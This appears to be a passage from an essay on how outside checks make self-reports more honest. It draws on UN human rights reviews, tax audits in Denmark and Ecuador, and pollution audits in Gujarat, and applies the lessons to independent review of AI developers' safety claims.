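The study tested the whole review cycle, including shadow reports, by comparing countries that had been through more cycles with countries that had been through fewer. It did not compare reviews with shadow reports to reviews without them, and reliable counts of shadow reports begin only in 2007, nearly three-quarters of the way through the period. So even if the 0.235 figure is correct, NGOs could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of it.

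The estimate also concerns conduct rather than honesty, because the model does not include candour scores. Creamer and Simmons did find more shadow reports where torture was more common, but practically no relationship between the number of shadow reports and the quality of the government's own report. They infer that NGOs respond to what governments do rather than to whitewashing. If so, an evasive report attracts no more critics than a frank one, which gives governments less reason to be frank. But two effects could be cancelling out, with NGOs pursuing the most evasive governments while other governments write more candidly because they expect critics.

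Local groups were also much more reluctant than international NGOs to report on governments that torture systematically. In those countries, the people who know the most about the abuses are the least able to report them, so the government may have little to fear from filing a false report unless an international organisation can get the facts.

### How review could work despite an evasive report

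Creamer and Simmons argue that review has consequences even when the government's report is evasive or inaccurate. In their account, governments and their agents torture when nobody who could punish them knows about it, when few people think it wrong, or when they are confident that it works. A review can change the first two conditions. In 2006, for example, the committee told the United States that torture was not limited to "prolonged mental harm", which also clarified the rule for everyone else. Committee members can also press a delegation for facts that its report leaves out.

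Governments may take the same criticism more seriously from the committee than from an NGO, because they find it harder to dismiss independent experts as political opponents or agents of the West. Reviews also happen only every few years, so they stand out from the steady flow of complaints. On this view, even a poor report has some use, because it gives others an occasion to contradict it.

Creamer and Simmons looked for evidence in Latin America, where press coverage rose around torture reviews and some of it was detailed. The Mexican newspaper *La Reforma* published thirty-one articles mentioning the convention from 1995 onwards, eleven of them about the reviews or the committee's recommendations. Some of the Mexican coverage described differences between the government's report and the shadow reports. The Venezuelan press almost ignored the process until the 2014 review, which led to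 twenty-five articles.

There was much less coverage in Brazil, Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, largely because the committee reviewed them less often. In Ecuador, a local foundation's shadow report had contradicted the government's account of its prisons. So many people at home may never hear of a contradiction on record in Geneva.

Creamer and Simmons also read legislative debates in Chile, Argentina and Mexico. Chilean organisations complained to the committee that their country's legal definition of torture was narrower than the convention's, and in 2009 the committee recommended changing it. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a law that September, citing the recommendation. The bill failed, but a group of deputies tried again in 2014, also citing the committee, and a new definition became law in November 2016. By then Congress had dropped an article that would have ruled out amnesties and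 time limits for torture.

In 2004 the committee recommended that Argentina create a body to inspect prisons and investigate torture. Little happened until a UN subcommittee visited in 2012. One senator then urged colleagues to pass the law quickly because the subcommittee would return, and it passed that November. The reports had put the idea on the agenda, but the visit seems to have prompted legislators to act. In Mexico, the committee criticised the country's torture laws in 2012, legislators cited the criticism in later debates, and Mexico passed a much stronger law in 2017.

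Creamer and Simmons do not claim that the committee caused these laws. Politicians often used its recommendations to support reforms they already wanted, and in Mexico the opposition used them to attack the government's record. The laws also came five to eight years after the recommendations, whereas the main statistical estimate extends only two years past a review. They therefore cannot explain an improvement so soon after the review that recommended them, but an effect that builds up over several review cycles could include delayed results of earlier cycles. Using outcomes three or four years after a review did not change the main findings.

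Creamer and Simmons chose the region because it had relatively democratic institutions, an active civil society and meaningful press freedom, which made these effects more likely to appear. They expect review to do less in stable autocracies, where people risk repression if they use the information to organise.

In a companion study of a different treaty, *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), Creamer and Simmons also found that governments' histories of reporting to the women's committee had a significant positive effect on women's rights. This makes it less likely that the torture result is specific to one committee. But the same two researchers produced both results, and both studies tested the reporting and review process as a whole, so neither can isolate the effect of the shadow reports.

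Their evidence from legislatures is also mixed. According to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, the University of Pennsylvania law school's account of the research, Argentine legislators often cited the women's convention when they passed reforms after the country's 2002 review. Mexican legislators cited the convention and the committee's recommendations more often than legislators elsewhere in the region. Yet discrimination and violence against women remained a problem in Mexico during the first twenty years after it ratified the treaty. References in parliament show that politicians have heard the criticism, but such references are a poor measure of how the people the treaty protects are treated.

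### Did the treaties make things worse, or did monitors look harder?

These findings went against much earlier opinion. In *Making Human Rights a Reality* (2013), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton wrote that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Creamer and Simmons quote the remark as an informal consensus that nobody had tested. *Justice Lost!*, an earlier article by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), takes a more qualified view of the treaties themselves. It cites growing evidence that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies and in countries with strong civil society activism. The law may therefore fail in the countries with the worst abuses. Creamer and Simmons have similar expectations about autocracies.

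*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared treaty membership with human rights ratings in 166 countries and found a more troubling result. Countries that had joined the torture convention had worse torture ratings than their wealth, level of democracy, involvement in wars and other characteristics would predict. Hathaway's researchers rated each country from 1 (best) to 5, using the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1985 to 1998.

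When Hathaway also allowed for lasting differences between countries, the link between joining and worse ratings was no longer statistically significant. The torture results are therefore better evidence that joining brought no detectable improvement than that it did harm. Hathaway's explanation is that ratification is an easy way to win approval. Because hardly anyone checks what happens afterwards, a government that ratifies can relieve the pressure for more difficult reforms. But Hathaway warns that countries with worse practices may be more inclined to join, and that outsiders may know more about abuses in countries that have joined.

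Hathaway studied the effect of joining a treaty, while Creamer and Simmons compared countries that had already joined. Both could be right, because joining may achieve little if a government then skips the reviews, and repeated review may improve the conduct of governments that take part.

Fariss objects to the ratings themselves. Over the decades, monitors investigated more places, learned more and began to count conduct they had once overlooked, so a country's rating could stay the same or get worse while its treatment of prisoners improved. On Hathaway's torture scale, a few isolated cases of torture for which the government had provided no redress put a country at 3, and "many" incidents put it at 5. The rating therefore gets worse if investigators gain access to more prisons and find abuses that had always gone on there.

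More countries joined the treaties during the same years, so rising standards could make membership look harmful. Hathaway's regressions allow for a general trend over time, which should remove some of this distortion. Fariss's model goes further by estimating how the standards changed and adjusting the scores to compensate. It assumes that records of large-scale killings kept to a constant standard, and the accuracy of the adjusted scores depends on that assumption. Creamer and Simmons cite a 2018 article in which Fariss reports a positive relationship between ratifying human rights treaties and complying with them.

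Creamer and Simmons used Fariss's adjusted scores, partly for this reason. But the scores still draw largely on outsiders' accounts, including the annual reports of Amnesty International and the State Department. Amnesty also sends shadow reports to the torture committee, so it contributes both to the review and to the scores used to judge whether the review worked.

This overlap could bias the result in either direction. A review may prompt NGOs to investigate a country more closely, lowering its score even as its conduct improves, and the study would then underestimate the benefit. Or the police may learn to use methods that leave no marks, raising the score without making prisoners any better off. Fariss's adjustment corrects for standards that rise for all countries over time, but not for extra scrutiny or better concealment in one country after its review. Tax inspectors can check a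 return against an employer's payroll, but researchers have no equivalent record of what happens in police cells.

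## Tax returns and factory emissions: direct tests of honesty

Tax authorities and pollution regulators can often get a second figure for the same quantity a taxpayer or factory has reported. For example, employers report the wages they pay, and an engineer can take another sample from the same chimney. Researchers have used these second figures to measure how many reports are false and what makes reports more accurate.

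The right kind of outside check can make reports much more honest. Danish taxpayers hid almost none of the income that someone else also reported. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report excessive pollution as legal after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who rechecked their work. In Ecuador, though, firms that corrected their reported revenue after a warning also claimed higher costs, so they paid little extra tax.

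### When it pays to admit a fault

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies the same choice AI developers face between admitting a breach and hiding it. Admitting it makes sense when the penalty for doing so is no more than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Suppose a factory has spilled chemicals into a river. It would pay 30 if it admitted the spill and 100 if the regulator caught it hiding the spill. Inspectors find 20 percent of hidden spills, so hiding costs 20 on average and the factory keeps quiet. Then a residents' group starts testing the river. The group finds 25 percent of spills, independently of the inspectors. A spill now escapes both with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the chance of discovery rises to 40 percent. Hiding now costs 40 on average, so the factory does better to admit the spill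 and pay 30.

The residents change the factory's decision only because they find spills that the inspectors would have missed. If they found only the same spills as the inspectors, the chance of discovery would stay at 20 percent. The residents also deter some spills. Before they arrived, the factory would spill whenever doing so saved it more than 20, but now it spills only when the saving exceeds 30, the cost of spilling and admitting it.

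Mistakes by the outsiders weaken both effects. If inspectors and residents together miss half the spills they would otherwise have found, hiding a spill costs 20 again and the factory stops reporting them. False accusations reduce the benefit of staying clean. Suppose the outsiders check 40 percent of the factories that report no spill and wrongly accuse one in ten of the clean ones they check. A clean factory then pays 4 on average (0.4 × 0.1 × 100), so staying clean saves it 26 instead of 30.

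A regulator can also encourage honesty by lowering the penalty for admission. Kaplow and Shavell show that it can set this penalty equal to the average cost of hiding, which was 20 before the residents arrived. Factories then spill as often as before, but inspectors no longer need to visit those that admit spills. If 40 out of 100 factories spill and inspectors visit one in five at random, they make 20 visits. Once the 40 admit their spills, inspectors can keep the risk of discovery the same with 12 visits to the other 60.

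Under the model, inspectors should check most often those who report no breach when breaches differ in seriousness, because a false claim of innocence avoids the most punishment. By the same reasoning, reviewers should spend more effort on a system card that reports no problems than on one that admits several serious problems.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons why people still hide so much. The discount for admitting a breach may be too small. Some people underestimate the risk or do not know that they broke a rule. Others know that their breach would be unusually hard to detect. This last reason may often apply to an AI developer, since it knows which of its test results have left no trace outside the company.

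### Does a direct question help?

In this model, lying and staying silent hide something equally well. Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, tested whether people treat the two alike. They recruited 115 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Queensland. Each participant made production decisions for an imaginary business over 30 rounds and could pay to make an accident less likely.

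In the last 20 rounds, participants could report their accidents. After each accident, the computer asked 59 of them whether they wanted to report it. The other 56 had to file a report every round, and after an accident they chose between "I had an accident" and "I did not have an accident". Both groups faced the same penalties. The researchers set the fine for reporting above the average cost of hiding, so that all but the most cautious participants would gain by being dishonest.

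Participants who had to file a report admitted 20 percent of their accidents, while those who could stay silent admitted 10 percent. Friesen and Gangadharan conclude that people's dislike of telling an outright lie was stronger than their willingness to volunteer the truth. But only 4 percent of participants reported every accident, and around half never reported one.

This gives some support to the UN procedure in which a committee sends a government written questions before the government reports. A developer could similarly have to state whether it has run any dangerous-capability tests that it has not published. To hide a test, it would then have to lie rather than just leave the test out. The experiment suggests that such questions help, but also that most people will still lie if they gain from it. Companies may respond less to the questions than students did. A student who lied knew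 the truth and decided alone, whereas the person who drafts a company's answer may not know about the fault and may share responsibility for the wording with several colleagues.

### Income that someone else reports

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it randomly chose people from both halves and sent them letters threatening an audit.

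The audits found that taxpayers had hidden very little of the income that third parties, such as employers, also reported. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for this income and 37 percent for income that no third party reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. These figures imply that Danes hid about 2 percent of their income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden money came from the other 5 percent.

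The NBER's research summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, attributes the low overall rate mainly to the difficulty of cheating rather than to taxpayers' moral reluctance. The comparison between the two kinds of income is observational, because nobody randomly assigned people to earn wages or run a shop. Shopkeepers might be less honest than employees, but they would have to be extremely dishonest to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The audits may also have missed some hidden cash, which would make the true gap even wider.

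The audits and letters do provide experimental evidence. Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year. Letters threatening an audit, which arrived before people filed their returns, also raised the income they declared, and letters that gave a higher probability of an audit raised it more. As the model predicts, people became more honest when they thought detection was more likely.

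### Who chooses and pays the outsider

An employer has its own reasons to report wages, and the employee does not pay it for a favourable report. Many professional auditors, however, are paid by the companies they audit. From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons and measured pollutants in the air and water.

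The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and they let the regulator withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories could still look for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, on average, although the measurements for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

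Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. Of the 473 factories in the study, they randomly assigned about half to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
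- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors partly for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, engineers also rechecked some of the factories that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. The auditors had reported 73 percent of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19 percent. A reading just below the limit was presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than an implausibly low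 one.

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths. Some cheating continued, with auditors in the new system reporting 39 percent of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the engineers' rechecks.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported fewer readings as compliant at factories that had neither chosen nor paid them. Their honesty depended heavily on the terms of the job, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

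The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee if there were no rechecks, and could still win business by being known as lenient if assignment were not random. Reported pollution also jumped in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus began for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

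These results are about the outsiders' honesty. The factories did not report their own emissions separately, so the study could not test whether an honest audit leads to an honest self-report. It does show that a supposedly independent report can be almost worthless when the organisation under review chooses and pays the person who writes it.

### What happens when no penalty follows

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

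The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Even an accurate audit was therefore unlikely to get a factory slightly over the limit punished, so the audits gave it little reason to clean up.

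Penalties were even weaker in Ecuador. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority sent to firms in 2011 and 2012. The authority had compared the firms' old tax returns with records from their customers, credit card companies, banks and customs. In the notices, it told each firm that these records showed more revenue than the firm had declared, and asked for a corrected return.

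In the three rounds of notices, only 19, 11 and 16 percent of firms filed a correction. Some of the emails bounced, but too few to explain such a low response. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which the authority could not afford. Firms with large discrepancies were about as likely to respond as firms with small ones.

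In the model, getting caught means being both detected and punished. These firms knew the authority had detected the missing revenue, but evidently most doubted it would punish them.

### Correcting one figure and changing another

In two of the rounds in Ecuador, the notice stated how much revenue the authority had found. More than a third of the firms that filed corrections in those rounds changed their declared revenue to exactly that amount, and firms that raised their revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. In the round that gave no figure, firms that raised their revenue added an average of only 36 cents per dollar.

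This suggests that an outsider who reveals what it knows may get an admission of exactly that much. The authority's figures left out most cash sales, so a firm that matched them had probably still not declared everything. But firms that received notices without figures admitted even less, apparently because they underestimated how much the authority knew. Those notices dealt with older returns, so the comparison between rounds is not a clean experiment.

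The firms also raised their claimed costs by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Ecuador taxes profit, which is revenue minus costs, so they owed little more than before. The example below uses the sample revenue figures from the authority's notice, an invented cost figure and the average adjustments.

| | Original return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $250,764 |
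| Costs | $180,000 | $237,853 |
| Profit | $10,500 | $12,911 |

The authority has found $64,800 of missing revenue, and the firm has admitted $60,264 of it. Yet its declared profit rises by only $2,411. Ecuadorian firms must share 15 percent of their profit with their workers and pay 25 percent tax on the rest, so the firm owes about $512 more tax than before. If it had admitted all the missing revenue and left its declared costs unchanged, the increase would have been $13,770.

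Customs and suppliers' records left many costs uncovered, and the authority could not tell whether those costs were real without a full audit. Firms used this gap by adding to administrative costs, such as legal and consulting services, more often than to production costs. The item they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

Some of the added costs may have been genuine. The tax authority looks for suspiciously low profit margins, so a firm that hides sales has a reason to hide purchases too and appear small. About 5 percent of returns from firms that owed tax listed lower costs than other parties' records showed. But it is unlikely that so many firms had forgotten both revenue and almost equal costs, sometimes amounting to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carrillo and colleagues cannot rule out every innocent explanation, but they conclude that at least some of the costs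 were probably fake.

Firms that received no notice rarely amended their old returns, so the notices almost certainly caused these changes, even though the authority did not choose the recipients at random. If all the firms in the two later rounds had accepted the authority's figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $193 million more in tax. The firms that filed corrections accounted for about $23 million of this, but the notices brought in only about $2 million. The firms that responded offset most of their share by also reporting higher costs, but the government lost far more because most firms did not respond.

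Carrillo and colleagues also point to research on customs in the Philippines, where importers switched to another way of avoiding duty after the government cracked down on one. Firms can also escape a check by not filing a report. About 30 percent of the factories in the Gujarat study filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty factories in the old system.

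### Which AI safety claims could outsiders check like this?

Across these studies, outside checks worked best when the outsider measured the same quantity as the reporter, did not depend on the reporter for work or pay, and could expect a false report to lead to a penalty. The Ecuador case also shows that the outsider must check everything that determines the final result, or the reporter can adjust the unchecked parts. AI safety claims vary widely in how far they allow such checks. The claims in this table are invented.

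| Claim | Could an outsider measure the same thing? |
|---|---|
| The model refused 97 percent of the requests in a named test | Yes, with the same test and the same version of the model |
| Staff found the fault on 3 March and fixed it on 10 March | Yes, with dated internal records |
| The model does not significantly help a novice to make a chemical weapon | Partly. An experiment can measure the help, but people must first agree how much is significant |
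| The safeguards are appropriate | No, unless the developer defines "appropriate" |
| The model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | No. A reviewer can test the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate, but has no second measurement to compare it with |

A refusal rate is the closest equivalent to a chimney reading. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The team would have to use the same version of the model, so the developer would need to keep a copy of each version it had reported on.

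The Gujarat method is much less suitable for judgements about overall risk. The fund could pay auditors for accuracy because two people who measure the same chimney properly should get similar results, whereas honest experts can disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Reviewers paid for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to guess that team's opinion instead of giving their own. A second review can still expose a false premise or a missing test, but it cannot establish the true level of risk.

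Independent review is easiest for claims about public models. Anyone can buy access to such a model and test it without the developer's permission, within any limits set by its terms of use. Checking claims about internal models or company records requires the developer's cooperation, which gives the developer some influence over the review. This problem also applies to METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Even an unpaid reviewer may soften its criticism to avoid losing access next time.

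A central fund that assigned reviewers to developers would remove some of this pressure. Duflo and colleagues knew of no auditing market that worked this way, but the regulator in Gujarat used such a system for two years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. This probably applies to AI companies, since a reviewer who started afresh each year might never understand the internal systems well enough to find an omission. But longer assignments would also give reviewer and developer more time to become comfortable with each other, so random rechecks would still be useful.

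Penalties for misleading AI disclosures depend partly on the law, which varies from place to place, and partly on whether customers and investors care. Developers who face neither legal nor commercial penalties can ignore a correct counter-report, as most of the firms in Ecuador ignored their notices.

Even a developer that responds may do what the other firms in Ecuador did. Suppose a reviewer shows that a model complies with 8 percent of dangerous requests, when its system card lists 3 percent. The developer corrects the figure but adds that its internal monitoring, which the reviewer cannot inspect, catches nearly all the remaining cases. The new figure is accurate, but the developer still concludes that the model is safe. The monitoring may really be that good, just as some of the added costs in Ecuador may have been real. But a researcher who compared only the two percentages would record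 an improvement in honesty without knowing whether the developer's conclusion had become more accurate.

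## The Universal Periodic Review: allies, government-run NGOs and reprisals

In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), a UN procedure that began in 2008, governments judge one another's human rights records instead of leaving that to a committee of experts. Diplomats have reasons to go easy on the governments they review, such as alliances, arms sales and aid. These differ from the incentives of pollution auditors in Gujarat, who filed false readings while the factories chose and paid them.

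Governments criticise their allies more gently than their rivals in these reviews, but they are also more willing to accept an ally's criticism. Some governments crowd out independent critics with NGOs they run, and some punish people who bring evidence to the UN. Independent critics can also be wrong, and fear of reprisals makes their mistakes harder to catch.

### Governments as reviewers

*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) traces the UPR to the failure of an earlier body, the Commission on Human Rights. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, complained that states sought seats on the commission to protect themselves from criticism or to criticise others. A year later the UN replaced the commission with the Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states and reviews every country in turn. Annan hoped this would make the process less political and less selective.

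Delegates work from three documents. The government under review writes a national report, much as it would for a treaty body. The UN's human rights office writes the other two, one compiling what treaty bodies and other UN experts have found about the country and one summarising what NGOs and other outsiders have submitted. A long shadow report may therefore reach the delegates as a few lines.

The review itself lasts three and a half hours. The government under review has 70 minutes to speak, and all the other governments share 140. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), 161 countries spoke for 45 seconds each when the council reviewed China in January 2024, which is too short to cross-examine a delegation. NGOs cannot speak at this stage, so the imaginary lawyers' association would have to persuade a government to mention its forty complaints of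 beatings.

The other governments make recommendations, and the government under review must state publicly which ones it accepts. It then has about four and a half years to act on them before its next review, where it must follow up.

Every UN member took part in the first round of the UPR, from 2008 to 2011, but governments often failed to submit the reports they owed to the torture committee. Participation may be better at the UPR partly because a government can count on its allies to speak.

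### How friends criticise

Tunisia was an autocracy when the council reviewed it in 2008. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 congratulated it on its human rights record. Japan, which gave it aid, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. Speaking time is short, so a government gains by asking its friends to sign up to speak, often on the understanding that it will return the favour.

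Terman and Voeten tested whether friendly states usually behave like this, using 41,066 recommendations from the UPR's first twenty sessions. UPR Info, a non-profit, had labelled each recommendation by topic and the action demanded. Terman and Voeten sorted the demands into three levels of severity.

| Level | What the reviewer asks for | Share that governments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing or very little, such as sharing best practices | 96 percent |
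| 2 | General action, such as engaging with a problem | 84 percent |
| 3 | A change in behaviour | 56 percent |

Terman and Voeten then paired each government under review with every other UN member that could have spoken, which gave 58,224 pairs. The potential reviewer made a recommendation in about a quarter of them. They looked for four kinds of tie between the two governments: similar votes in the UN General Assembly, a formal military alliance, arms sales and aid.

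Governments that voted like the country under review, its military allies and its aid donors were more likely to speak, but they made milder recommendations. Average severity fell by 0.13 points on the three-point scale for each standard deviation of closeness in voting, and was 0.04 points lower for allies. The estimates imply that recommendations from a donor that sent a tenth of its aid to the country would be 0.06 to 0.08 points milder. These differences are modest, and military allies still made 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity.

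Governments were also more likely to accept criticism from friendly countries. For each standard deviation of closeness in voting, a government was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, or 8 points if the recommendation was at the highest level. It was 5 points more likely to accept one from a country that sold it arms. The results for alliances and aid were less consistent. Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from countries with better human rights records than their own, by about 4 points for each unit of difference on Fariss's protection scale.

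Terman and Voeten's explanation is that a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as an attempt to damage it. A friend risks a useful relationship by complaining, so its complaint is a credible sign that it cares about the issue. The government may then give way to protect the relationship.

Terman and Voeten describe the recommendations they compared as substantively identical, but these are less closely matched than that suggests, because their statistics adjust only for eight broad topics and three levels of severity. Suppose an ally urges a government to put a doctor in every police station, and a rival urges it to prosecute its interior minister for torture. Both could count as level 3 recommendations on the same topic, even though the ally has asked for much less.

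Friends do seem to choose easier subjects. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Byun showed with UPR data that governments criticise their rivals on sensitive issues that undermine a regime's power and legitimacy, but raise safer topics with friends. The topic matters because, in Terman and Voeten's data, governments were 10 points more likely than the baseline to accept recommendations about women, children and trafficking, and 4 points less likely to accept those about physical integrity, which covers torture and the death penalty. If friends also pick the easier requests within each topic, they will look more persuasive than they are.

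Peer review probably does little to expose a dishonest national report. Terman and Voeten note that the recommendations rarely reveal previously unknown abuses. In the simple model of concealment, friendly governments hardly change *p*, the chance of exposure, but they could raise *s*, the extra penalty for hiding something, because the government under review wants things from them. If they stay silent about a documented omission, that government learns that the penalty for omitting things is small.

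UPR Info calculated that within two and a half years, governments had fully or partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted and 19 percent of those they did not. But governments may mainly accept recommendations they already intend to carry out. Terman and Voeten do not claim to know whether the UPR changes conduct, and they did not score the national reports for candour.

### Experts can be biased too

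The torture committee's criticism also varies with countries' diplomatic alignment, even though treaty bodies should be less political than the UPR because their members sit as independent experts. The committee's concluding observations list positive points and points of concern separately, so both are easy to count. Between 2002 and 2017, countries that voted with the United States more often in the General Assembly received more praise relative to criticism. The pattern holds after adjustments for repression, democracy, wealth and press coverage. Voting with China or Russia brought no similar benefit.

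Money is one possible explanation. The United States has been the UN's largest funder, and in 2008 it said it would withhold its share of the Human Rights Council's budget because it thought the council was treating an ally unfairly. The UN office that supports committee members depends heavily on voluntary donations from governments, although the members themselves do not work for the United States.

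The correlation can't show that anyone softened a conclusion for this reason. In 2014, for example, the committee criticised Japan extensively and Ukraine very little, although Ukraine's government was much more repressive that year. Japan voted against the United States about twice as often as Ukraine did. But Japan is a close American ally and a large contributor to the UN, so a committee worried about money would have had reason to go easy on it. The committee may have had more information about Japan. Countries with more Western press coverage did tend to get harsher conclusions.

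Several versions of the calculation also suggest that more repressive governments got milder conclusions. A lack of information could also explain this, because local groups are reluctant to file shadow reports against governments that torture systematically. But the calculation treats years without a review as zeros, so neither result reliably shows how large the bias is.

### NGOs that speak for their government

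A government can also supply its own outsiders through government-organised NGOs, which it runs or directs but which present themselves as independent. For *China Targets*, an investigation published in 2025, ICIJ examined 106 NGOs from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that hold UN consultative status, which allows them to attend and speak at Human Rights Council sessions. It classed 59 as government-organised.

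According to ICIJ's account of its method, an NGO counted if it met any one of three tests: most of its money came from the Chinese state, a current government or party official held a leading post, or it had made pro-China statements at the UN. The last test is weak, because an independent organisation can sincerely agree with its government. But officials held senior posts in at least 46 of the 59 NGOs, so at most 13 can have qualified through their statements alone. Twelve of the NGOs also let the Communist Party intervene in their decisions, which can include the choice of leaders.

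In 2018, the speaker lists for council sessions included three Chinese NGOs. By 2024 they included 33, which appeared about 300 times. Elsewhere, ICIJ describes the growth as more than twentyfold, but an increase from three to 33 is elevenfold. The journalists reviewed hundreds of the NGOs' statements and found none that criticised China.

A few months after China's 2024 review, the government responded to the recommendations at a session with only ten speaking slots for NGOs. Chinese government-organised NGOs filled five of them. One woman, who spoke for a crafts council and an ethnic minority association, praised China's support for handicrafts and accused unnamed critics of smearing the country.

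A speech like this can help the government without persuading anyone, because it takes up time a critic could have used and adds to the number of organisations that appear to confirm the official account. Treaty bodies could be vulnerable to the same tactic, because they seem to rely on NGO information mainly when several organisations agree. If five organisations take direction from one government, a committee should count them as one source.

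Such organisations are difficult to keep out. Under UN rules, an NGO must not be created by a government, and applicants for consultative status must disclose any state funding and any officials on their boards. UN staff make basic checks, then diplomats on the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations examine the applications. By ICIJ's count, half of the committee's members over the past ten years have been authoritarian states.

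Any member can postpone an application by asking a trivial question. China has obstructed applicants more than any other member, according to an analysis by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which trains activists to work with the UN. The Hong Kong Democracy Council, whose members campaign against abuses in Hong Kong, sees no chance of getting status and works through other NGOs instead.

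ICIJ put its findings to the organisations concerned. China's embassy in Washington did not directly answer questions about the NGOs, but wrote that China had contributed "constructively to global human rights governance". Three leaders of the China Society for Human Rights Studies, the most active of the NGOs, hold Communist Party positions. The society's representative said it was simply an academic institution.

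The UN's human rights office replied that it cannot separate authentic NGOs from inauthentic ones, because the distinction would be unworkable and open to abuse. The risk of abuse is real, since a government that calls its critics foreign agents would want a say in which NGOs the UN treats as genuine. It might be safer to let everyone speak and publish each speaker's state funding and official posts, which applicants already have to disclose.

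### Reprisals against people who give evidence

Cao Shunli, a Chinese activist, wanted citizens to be able to contribute to the report their government was preparing for its 2013 review. That summer she staged a two-month sit-in outside the foreign ministry. In September she disappeared after going to Beijing's airport to fly to a training course in Geneva. Weeks later the authorities confirmed they were holding her on a charge of "picking quarrels and making trouble". Her health collapsed in detention, where she reportedly did not receive adequate medical care, and she died in March 2014.

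In 2015 China told the Human Rights Council that Cao was not a human rights defender. It has also said that nobody suffers reprisals for taking part in lawful activities, but this assurance means little when the government decides what is lawful. A decade after Cao's death, Chinese human rights defenders' participation in UN activities had fallen to a record low, according to the UN's human rights office.

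Critics who live abroad are also at risk. ICIJ and its partners interviewed 15 activists and lawyers who described surveillance or harassment in Geneva by people they suspected of acting for China. In March 2024, 15 activists met the UN's human rights chief in secret at ISHR's office, because several no longer dared to enter the UN grounds. Shortly before the meeting, four uninvited visitors who claimed to belong to a human rights association from Guangdong arrived and asked about it. Two activists later reported that someone in a van had appeared to photograph them.

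The UN Secretary-General publishes an annual report on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. The latest covers May 2025 to April 2026 and includes cases from 32 states, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate* (2026). At least 43 people and four organisations suffered reprisals across borders, including arbitrary detention, physical attacks, surveillance and the confiscation of passports. More than half of those states also applied, passed or amended laws that restrict the work of civil society.

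Eight of the 32 states, including China, Egypt, France and India, were members of the Human Rights Council at the time, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026). The Secretary-General left out verified claims about four more countries to protect the victims. Being on the list doesn't prove that a state's government was responsible, because the report also covers reprisals by non-state actors.

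The number of states is a poor measure of whether reprisals are increasing. ISHR's *HRC60* gives the same total of 32 states for the previous year's report, including ten council members. Many victims never come forward, and the UN does not include every case it receives. It left the Guangdong visitors out of its 2024 report because the information did not fully meet its criteria.

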